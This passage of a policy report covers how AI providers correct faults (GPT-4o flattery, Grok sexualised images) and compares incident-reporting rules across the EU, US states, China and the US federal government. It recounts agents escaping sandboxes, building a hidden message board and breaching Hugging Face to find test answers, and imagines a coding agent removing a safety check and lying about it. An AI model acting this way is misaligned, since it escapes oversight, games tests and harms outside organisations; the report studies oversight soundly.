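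OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it started returning ChatGPT to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems, so some users had the flattering model for around five days.

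The fault came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and trusted the users' ratings. It has since described this as "the wrong call". It promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

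OpenAI made this correction quickly and fairly openly, without a regulator having to order it. It was an easy case for a rollback because the previous version was recent and OpenAI controlled every copy. How well the correction worked is harder to judge, since OpenAI published no figures on how much flattery remained after the prompt change or after the rollback. The old version was probably not free of flattery, as the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the restored version more balanced and said it was still testing further fixes.

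The case also rules out user ratings as proof that a correction worked. If users like flattery, their ratings may fall when a provider removes it, and a provider that relied on those ratings would conclude that the correction had failed.

### Grok's image editing

The restrictions on Grok took much longer to have a clear effect, if they have had one. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X. Its image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in Rankin (2026), *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Users soon asked it to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that Grok produced and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

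The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

X kept Grok's image feature running but restricted it in steps. First, according to DW, xAI limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers so that anonymous users could not abuse them. This made abusers easier to identify, but the tool could still be abused in the same ways. On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothing. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), this block also applied to paying subscribers. X also blocked the generation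 of such images in places where they are illegal.

Blocking by location corrects a breach of local law without changing how the model behaves. The announcement also mentioned only the Grok account and Grok within X. Vergnolle finds that the company offers Grok in three variants, and a correction to one need not reach the others. X did not explain whether its measures were filters or changes to the model, so outsiders could not judge how durable they were.

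The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the editing block was not yet working. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. This is a separate failure, because a filter on new images does not remove existing ones. A rule like China's Article 14 would require the provider to remove those too.

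Later findings were more damaging. When prompted, Grok still generated sexualised images of people even if the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which credits Reuters. The October article doesn't say who ran the tests or when, so they don't show how Grok behaved that month. Still, a filter that allows such requests is missing nearly the easiest case to catch, because the user has stated the lack of consent.

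The companies blame the users. SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, told the Associated Press that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. Virginia's attorney general argues in the lawsuit that the weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", since the company marketed a "spicy mode" for nudity. If that is right, filters alone were a poor remedy, because the company would also have had to drop part of its product.

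The official inquiries are unfinished. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), listed the case as open at its last update on 14 October. In February and March Ofcom had planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling after X fixed a fault that had let users see pornography without verifying their age.

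If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before making a final one. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't examine the generation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover it.

The European Commission is running its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Vergnolle, it had not reached a decision as of 3 December 2026, and none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Virginia and Oregon filed their lawsuits only on 23 November. X's January restrictions have been in place for almost a year without either regulator ruling on whether they were adequate.

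### Showing that a correction worked

Neither company published the kind of evidence that would settle the question. The natural thing to measure is the number of conversations that the monitoring software flags, before and after the correction, but this number can mislead badly. In the example with 1,000,000 conversations a day, a detector with 95% recall and 1% false alarms raises 10,940 flags. Suppose a correction halves the real problems from 1,000 to 500. The detector now raises

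0.95 × 500 + 0.01 × 999,500 = 10,470 flags,

which is only 4% fewer. The provider could take that for ordinary variation between days, although it has halved the harm. The number of cases that human reviewers confirm would fall from 950 to 475, so this is the figure to report.

Tests on prepared questions have a different weakness, which also affects the Chinese question bank. A short run of good answers is weak evidence that a fault has been corrected. If the corrected model shows the fault in none of *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, the fault could still appear in up to 1% of similar conversations, or 2,000 a day on a service that has 200,000 such conversations daily. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean tests. Software can run that many overnight, but people can't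 mark them all, so the result also depends on how reliably the automatic marker detects the fault.

The tests should include the original failures, rewordings of them, and harmless requests that resemble them. A provider that keeps the results with the dates of the fault and each change would have a good record for Article 24. It could also use the results for the part of the Chinese safety assessment that covers progress in fixing major problems.

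### Whether retraining lasts

Filters fail when users find a way around them. Retraining is supposed to be better because it changes what the model tends to do, but the change may not extend to situations the training did not cover.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite a different task from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training instead on cases that resembled the test improved the model's score on it, but separate audits found no such improvement.

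The Chinese standard recommends targeted fine-tuning and suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model. This approach is close to the method that worked worst. If a provider uses 500 examples of flattery to correct its companion chatbot, the chatbot may stop praising bad business plans but still agree with a user who says her friends are against her.

Even the better method may not carry over to a companion's flattery. The near-zero result comes from a test with fictional dilemmas, whereas flattery can build up over weeks of conversation with a real person. Kutasov and colleagues also worked with older models, so a provider would have to repeat the comparison on its own model before relying on the method.

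Any later round of training can also undo a correction. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had a reward signal that limited flattery, but unintentionally weakened it by adding new signals. Providers therefore need to keep testing for a fault long after they consider it corrected.

Removing a filter as soon as the retrained model passes its tests would therefore be unwise. If the filter checks the model's replies before users see them, the provider can leave it on and count how many it stops. If that number stays close to zero for some months, across subjects not in the training examples, the provider has fairly good evidence that the model itself has changed.

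## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Providers make most corrections without reporting them to an authority. They have to report only certain kinds of fault, usually those that have hurt someone. The regimes differ on which faults must be reported, to whom and how soon. Fixed deadlines range from one hour to fifteen days, and some duties have no fixed deadline.

### The European Union

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for generative services because a chatbot usually causes harm through what a person does after reading its answer.

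Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) does not set a deadline in days.

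Providers that have signed the European Commission's Code of Practice get fixed deadlines from its Commitment 9. The time for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

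The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The provider need not be certain, and it is enough to suspect that involvement is reasonably likely. Suppose a power company's control system fails on 1 June. The model's provider reads about the failure on 10 June but has no reason to suspect that its model was involved until 20 June, when it finds an agent's commands in its logs. The first report is due by 22 June, three weeks after the failure.

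Providers have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. This is probably because a breach can still spread, whereas it takes some investigation to find out whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's involvement, the provider's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. The root cause analysis and any related patterns found through monitoring can follow. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures, so the provider has some influence over when the 60 days begin. The provider must keep the documentation for at least five years.

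Signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents to them. These measures partly make up for developers' limited view of what happens in other companies' products.

The five-day category has a legal weakness because a cybersecurity breach is not among the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A provider could argue that it need not report the theft of its model's parameters until the thieves cause one of those harms. A signatory would be unwise to rely on this argument, since the Code expressly lists such theft, but a provider that hasn't signed could make it more easily.

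The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Providers can use the template to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission has also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers would have good reason to include as little as possible in the first report.

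High-risk systems have separate reporting rules in Article 73. Their providers must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened as soon as they establish that the system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. They must normally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states.

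Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to roll back a faulty update at once should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version first.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how Article 73 should work. The draft guidance does not cover Article 55 and aims to match the OECD's common reporting framework where possible. The draft template has five sections, including administrative information and data on the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. From December 2027, a company that runs a recruitment tool on its own frontier model may have to report the same event to two authorities on separate forms. Latham &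 Watkins advise companies subject to both articles to align their reporting processes.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
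- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. A signatory to the European Code must report the theft of a model's parameters within five days, but California doesn't require a report until someone is hurt. The fourth kind requires no harm, but the developer has to judge how strongly the deception indicates a risk of catastrophe. A model's lie about having run a software test probably isn't reportable.

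Section 22757.13 of the enacted law requires every frontier developer to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A California Assembly analysis of the bill instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so a cautious developer would file the ordinary report as well.

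The report can be very short. The state asks for the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Unlike the European Code, the law doesn't require an analysis of the cause. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel.

New York's law uses the same term but allows only 72 hours for reporting, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk explains that reports go to New York's Department of Financial Services.

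The difference between the two states' deadlines may be smaller than it looks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the law before the March 2026 amendments, counts New York's 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". Under that wording, a developer that notices the first signs on 1 February and completes its investigation on 13 February would have until 16 February. If California treats the first signs as discovery, its 15 days end on the same date.

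The Department of Financial Services could settle this with a rule on how quickly a developer must reach a conclusion, since the amended law gives it broad rule-making power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A new office within the department can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative reporting standards, Davis Polk notes. That would spare developers a second report if the federal government wrote suitable rules.

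### China

Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires providers to report illegal content to the authorities but sets no deadline, form or minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would require a provider with millions of users to report every illegal answer it found, which neither providers nor the authorities are likely to want.

The deadlines in hours come from the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the CAC issued on 11 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. The measures bind domestic and foreign companies that build or operate networks in China, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*. The underlying duty to report is older and comes mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting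 Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains.

DLA Piper (2025) describes an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, with negative effects on the nation, society or economy. The CAC's published answers about the measures list software defects and human factors among the causes, so an incident need not involve an attacker. A model fault that exposes users' data therefore fits the definition easily, but dangerous advice from a chatbot to one person fits poorly because it doesn't damage the network or data.

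Sources give conflicting deadlines for reporting cyber incidents in China. ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025) states that ordinary operators have four hours to report and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* states that all operators have one hour, or 30 minutes for the most serious incidents.

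The text of the measures supports the first account. An ordinary operator, which would normally include a chatbot company, must report to the provincial branch of the CAC within four hours. An operator of critical information infrastructure must report to its supervising department and the police within one hour. The 30-minute limit applies to the supervising department, which must pass reports of the most serious incidents on to the national authorities.

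The measures grade incidents on four levels, and these deadlines apply to the top three. The lowest of those three, "relatively major", includes leaks of the personal information of more than one million people and direct losses of more than five million yuan. A leak becomes "major" at ten million people and "particularly major" at 100 million.

The first report identifies the operator and the system and describes the event, its grade, its effects and the measures taken so far. If the operator can't yet establish the cause or the likely course of events, it can add them later. It must submit a full review within 30 days after it finishes handling the incident.

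In September 2025 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published an emergency response guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and grades their severity. Its scheme is specific to generative AI, whereas the national measures deal mainly with damage to networks and data. As a practice guide, it isn't binding, so providers can use it to organise their response but must still meet the deadlines in the measures.

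### The US federal government

On 9 October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Officials called the process "not optional". The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement.

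Officials did not define an incident, set a number of hours, provide a form or name the office that should receive reports. They cited national security and a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but no statute. Curi and colleagues note that officials also left the enforcement mechanism and penalties unclear. Companies have good political reasons to comply, but the demand's legal force is doubtful, especially for companies that never signed the memorandum.

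A week later, NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA (a federal intelligence agency) and CISA (the federal agency that protects civilian networks) published a much more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) emphasises that the document is voluntary.

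The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action that results from an injection attack doesn't count as uninstructed. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

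Under the ten practices, companies should set their own criteria and severity scores, open a channel for reports from outsiders, and retain evidence. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies list severity scores as a subject for future work, so for now two companies could grade the same event quite differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists sharing information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

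The table brings these rules together. South Korea is absent because it has no separate deadline for incident reports.

| Rule | What to report | To whom | Clock starts | Time allowed | First report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
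| EU: Code, Commitment 9 | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | Awareness or reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Dates, harm, events, model, response, recommendations |
| EU: Article 73 (no practical effect before December 2027) | Serious incidents and widespread infringements involving high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | Causal link or its reasonable likelihood; outer limit runs from awareness | At once; at most 2, 10 or 15 days | Draft template with five sections |
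| California: SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Discovery | 15 days | Date, reasons, description, internal use or not |
| California: SB 53, imminent danger | Those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | Discovery of the danger | 24 hours | No set form |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | Determination that an incident occurred, on Fisher Phillips' account | 72 hours | Department may add detail by rule |
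| China: Interim Measures, Article 14 | Illegal content | Competent authorities | Discovery | No fixed limit | No set form |
| China: incident reporting measures | Cybersecurity incidents graded "relatively major" or higher | Provincial CAC; for critical infrastructure, supervising department and police | Detection | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Operator, system, event, grade, effects, measures |
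| US: White House demand | "Incidents involving their models" | Not specified | Not specified | "Immediately" | No set form |
| US: NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents | Affected parties, government, public | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### One leak under all the rules

Suppose a company trains its own frontier model, has signed the European Code, and runs a companion app in the EU, the United States and mainland China. The app stores memories of each user's conversations. On Monday 1 March 2027, an update breaks the separation between users, and the companions start including passages from other users' conversations in their replies.

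On Tuesday a user complains that her AI companion keeps mentioning the divorce of someone she has never met. The support staff assume that the model made it up. At 14:00 on Wednesday an engineer matches the details of the divorce to another user's conversation, and that evening the company rolls back the update. By noon on Friday the company knows that the leak exposed the conversations of three million people, including 1.2 million in China. On 12 March it learns that a woman in France went to hospital after a stranger posted her messages about self-harm online.

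| Rule | Does it cover the leak? | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| China: incident reporting measures | Yes, with more than a million people affected | Wednesday 3 March, 18:00 |
| China: Article 14 | Probably, since the replies violate people's privacy | No fixed time |
| US: White House demand | Yes, on its wording | "Immediately" |
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Yes | Saturday 6 March, 14:00 |
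| EU: Code, Commitment 9 | Probably | Monday 8 March if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, otherwise Thursday 18 March |
| EU: Article 73 | No, the app is not a high-risk system | None |
| California and New York: frontier laws | No | None |
| US: NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Probably not, since no agent overstepped its instructions | None |

The Chinese deadline depends on a count that the company won't have until Friday. The company could wait and argue that the four hours began only then, but it would have to explain to the CAC why it said nothing for two days about a leak it knew was real. Reporting on Wednesday and giving the number as unknown would be much safer.

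A leak of conversations is also an ordinary data breach. Under the EU's general data protection law, companies of any size must report such a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Data breach laws in American states may apply too, depending on what the conversations contain.

It is unclear whether a "cybersecurity breach" under the Code requires someone to break in. If it doesn't, the company has five days to report the leak. If it does, the leak probably counts as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the company has fifteen days. The hospital admission is serious harm to health and, if counted separately, must be reported by 27 March. The company can add it to the report on the leak instead.

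California's and New York's frontier laws do not require a report on a leak affecting three million people, because it is not one of the four kinds of incident they cover. The hospital admission probably doesn't change this, because even if the woman had injured herself, the company would have lost control of its memory store and not, in the usual sense, of its model.

A different cause could change the answer. Suppose that on 10 March investigators find that one of the company's coding agents had removed the check that kept users' memories apart because it was slowing down the agent's task, and had then told the engineers that the check was still running. This would be a control incident under the federal practices, and also a critical safety incident in California if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company reached that conclusion the same day, its reports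 would be due on 13 March in New York and on 25 March in California. If it decided that the agent had merely taken a shortcut, it would not have to report to either state.

A small company that rented its model from a developer would still have to meet the Chinese deadline and the EU's data protection deadline. Commitment 9 would apply only to the developer, which might not hear of the leak unless the small company told it.

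### Harm or near miss

Article 3(49) covers events that have led to harm. OlarteMoure paraphrase the definition as covering systems that cause "or may cause" harm, which would include near misses, but the Act's wording does not include them.

The AI Office can still learn of near misses indirectly in two ways under the Code. A provider includes data on them in a serious incident report if they seem connected to that incident. It must also update its risk report if near misses seriously undermine its case for accepting the risks, and give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A company with a hundred near misses and no serious incident could therefore avoid reporting any of them, provided it still considered the risks acceptable.

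Reporting only failures that cause harm loses a lot of information. If one in fifty safeguard failures ends in serious harm, and failures are independent, the chance that the first 20 all pass without such harm is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The authority would then probably have received no reports after 20 failures, although the provider had 20 chances to learn from them. The one-in-fifty rate is invented, but the real rate is presumably much lower for the rarer and more severe harms that the frontier laws address, and the authority would wait even longer for a report.

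The objection to reporting near misses is that the term can cover almost anything. Apollo Research note that a definition that is too narrow misses threats, one that is too wide creates needless work, and one that is too complicated takes staff time to apply. Their paper, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), proposes that providers write a "national security case" before deployment, arguing that their system is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident, and the provider would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it.

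In the example, the company might have claimed that no agent can disable a security check without a person's approval. The coding agent's action would then be reportable on 11 March at the latest, whether or not it had leaked anything. This test is clearer than asking whether the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. However, like the Californian and New York safety frameworks, it gives companies a reason to make vague promises, so a government agency would have to reject vague cases.

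Less serious near misses could go through a less formal channel. The slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish formal notification to a designated authority from continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A regulator could require immediate notice of the few near misses that might have killed someone, and collect simple monthly counts of the rest.

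### Fixed hours or "undue delay"

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. For AI incidents, two purposes require quite different deadlines. An authority needs a short warning quickly to contain a fault, but preventing the next one requires a thorough explanation, which takes time.

The invented leak shows how much a company might know at each deadline. After four hours it knows that some users have received strangers' messages, and after 72 hours it knows how many people the leak affected. It learns of the hospital admission only on the ninth day, and in the second version it finds the real cause on the seventh. A regulator that demanded a full report within four hours would get guesses, but if it allowed 15 days for the first report, it would hear of the leak long after the rollback.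 The Code and the Chinese measures both call for a brief first report and a fuller one later, which avoids these problems and seems clearly better than a single deadline.

A fixed time limit is easy to enforce because both sides can tell when it has passed, but companies tend to treat it as the normal time for reporting. Terms such as "without undue delay" and "immediately" could in principle require a report within an hour, but companies and authorities can disagree about how much delay was justified. Article 73 and the data protection law combine a general duty to report quickly with a fixed outer limit.

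When a reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts, because most of these deadlines depend on what the company knows. If the support staff had taken Tuesday's complaint seriously, every period would have started a day earlier. A company with worse monitoring might not have discovered the leak until May and could still have met every deadline. Reports in the EU and California must include the date of the incident, so an authority can at least see how long discovery took. But an authority could penalise a long delay only if the company had a separate duty to monitor, which California and New York do not explicitly impose.

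### Public or confidential

California keeps incident reports largely confidential. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive them, although companies' trade secrets may be redacted. The state may also share the reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security (California Legislature, section on incident reports).

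The White House took the opposite position in October 2026, when it told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. The federal agencies' tenth practice also calls for sharing information publicly, though only voluntarily.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank. A public report on how an agent disabled a security check might help an attacker do the same, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly read it. But if the report is confidential, other developers can't check their own agents for a fault they have never heard of, and people whose messages leaked can't protect themselves. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences incident reports to the state will have. If the public can't see the reports, it will have trouble finding out whether the state acted on them.

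Authorities can avoid much of this conflict by publishing some parts of a report sooner than others. They could release the date, the product, the kind of harm and the number of people affected within days, and withhold the technical cause until the developer has fixed the fault and warned other developers whose products might share it.

California law calls for yearly reports to the Legislature containing anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only a few companies train models above the law's threshold, so readers may still be able to guess which one was involved in an incident. The office may respond by leaving out the details that would make the report useful.

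## How the reporting rules handled the agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems without being told to. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one count of tens of thousands of incidents of agent misbehaviour at the leading developers. Four cases are documented well enough to test the reporting rules. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, took over a dormant German wiki and breached an Australian Medicare portal, and an Anthropic model filed visa applications with the US State Department.

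### The breach of Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. They worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent on 12 May left a note for others in an internal tool for distributing software, and the tool gradually became a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, which its sandbox should have prevented.

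An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents used the tool so heavily that it crashed, and the next day the company opened a security incident. Engineers closed one route into the tool, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the tool, which incidentally erased the message board. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and they let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

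In the test that led to the breach, agents had to break into software and retrieve hidden answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on outside services. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they eventually ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 used the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

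Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent and informed law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, the day its agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters. Its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, two days after the alert and 56 days after an agent first reached the internet.

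### OpenAI's pause and its other changes

OpenAI quarantined the main research model and paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks and also covered testing, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

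The company also made its sandboxes more isolated and extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Serious alerts page a responder, who is expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. New rules specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. These rules address the July failure most directly, because the tests resumed without anyone connecting the outage to what a team had seen in May.

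OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, the claim is about OpenAI's August monitors, which it tested on an incident it already understood. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring works well in daily operation, because a warning sign that appears across millions of agent runs produces too many alerts to be useful. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate that would answer this objection.

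OpenAI had run the tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But a developer that leaves those controls on in every test won't learn what the model could do without them. Tests run without the controls therefore need stronger isolation than an ordinary product does.

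### Does the EU duty cover a model under test?

On 31 July a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Anthropic's notice concerned a model that gained access to three outside organisations during tests. It is less clear that the law required either company to report.

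Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy think tank, thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55, which contains the duty, applies to providers of models already on the market. The model that drove the attack was an internal research model, and the agents were taking an internal test. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, reaches a similar result from the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a provider is someone who places a model on the market.

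By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The best support for calling this breach reportable is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that this model was already on sale in Europe. By OpenAI's account, agents running on it repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The exemption for testing before release fits poorly here because GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released.

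The incident probably falls under Article 55, but only because GPT-5.6 Sol happened to be involved. The research model could have done nearly all the same damage alone, and OpenAI would then have had a good argument for not reporting it. Even when a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol is involved, a company could try to report only that model's actions, which were the smaller part of this incident.

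The more natural reading of Article 2(8) is that the exemption did not end when the agents left the sandbox. Someone could argue otherwise, because the article does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face. This reading does have an odd result, since a planned trial would trigger more duties than an escape.

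### Was the harm serious?

Even for a released model, the Act requires a report only if the incident led to one of the serious harms in Article 3(49). The breach killed or injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, citing Bastians and Herbosch's article. So even the lawyers who consider the breach reportable seem to regard the definition as an obstacle.

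Two of the listed harms might still apply. Intruders with control over dozens of servers may have caused serious harm to property, although the Act doesn't specify how to measure such harm when the owner can rebuild the servers. The agents also obtained limited private data. If it included personal data, there may have been an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report. Commission guidelines also include such breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta stress that the guidelines aren't binding.

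### When did OpenAI become aware?

The Code's five-day period for a cybersecurity breach starts when the provider knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The table shows the deadline for each date that might count as the start.

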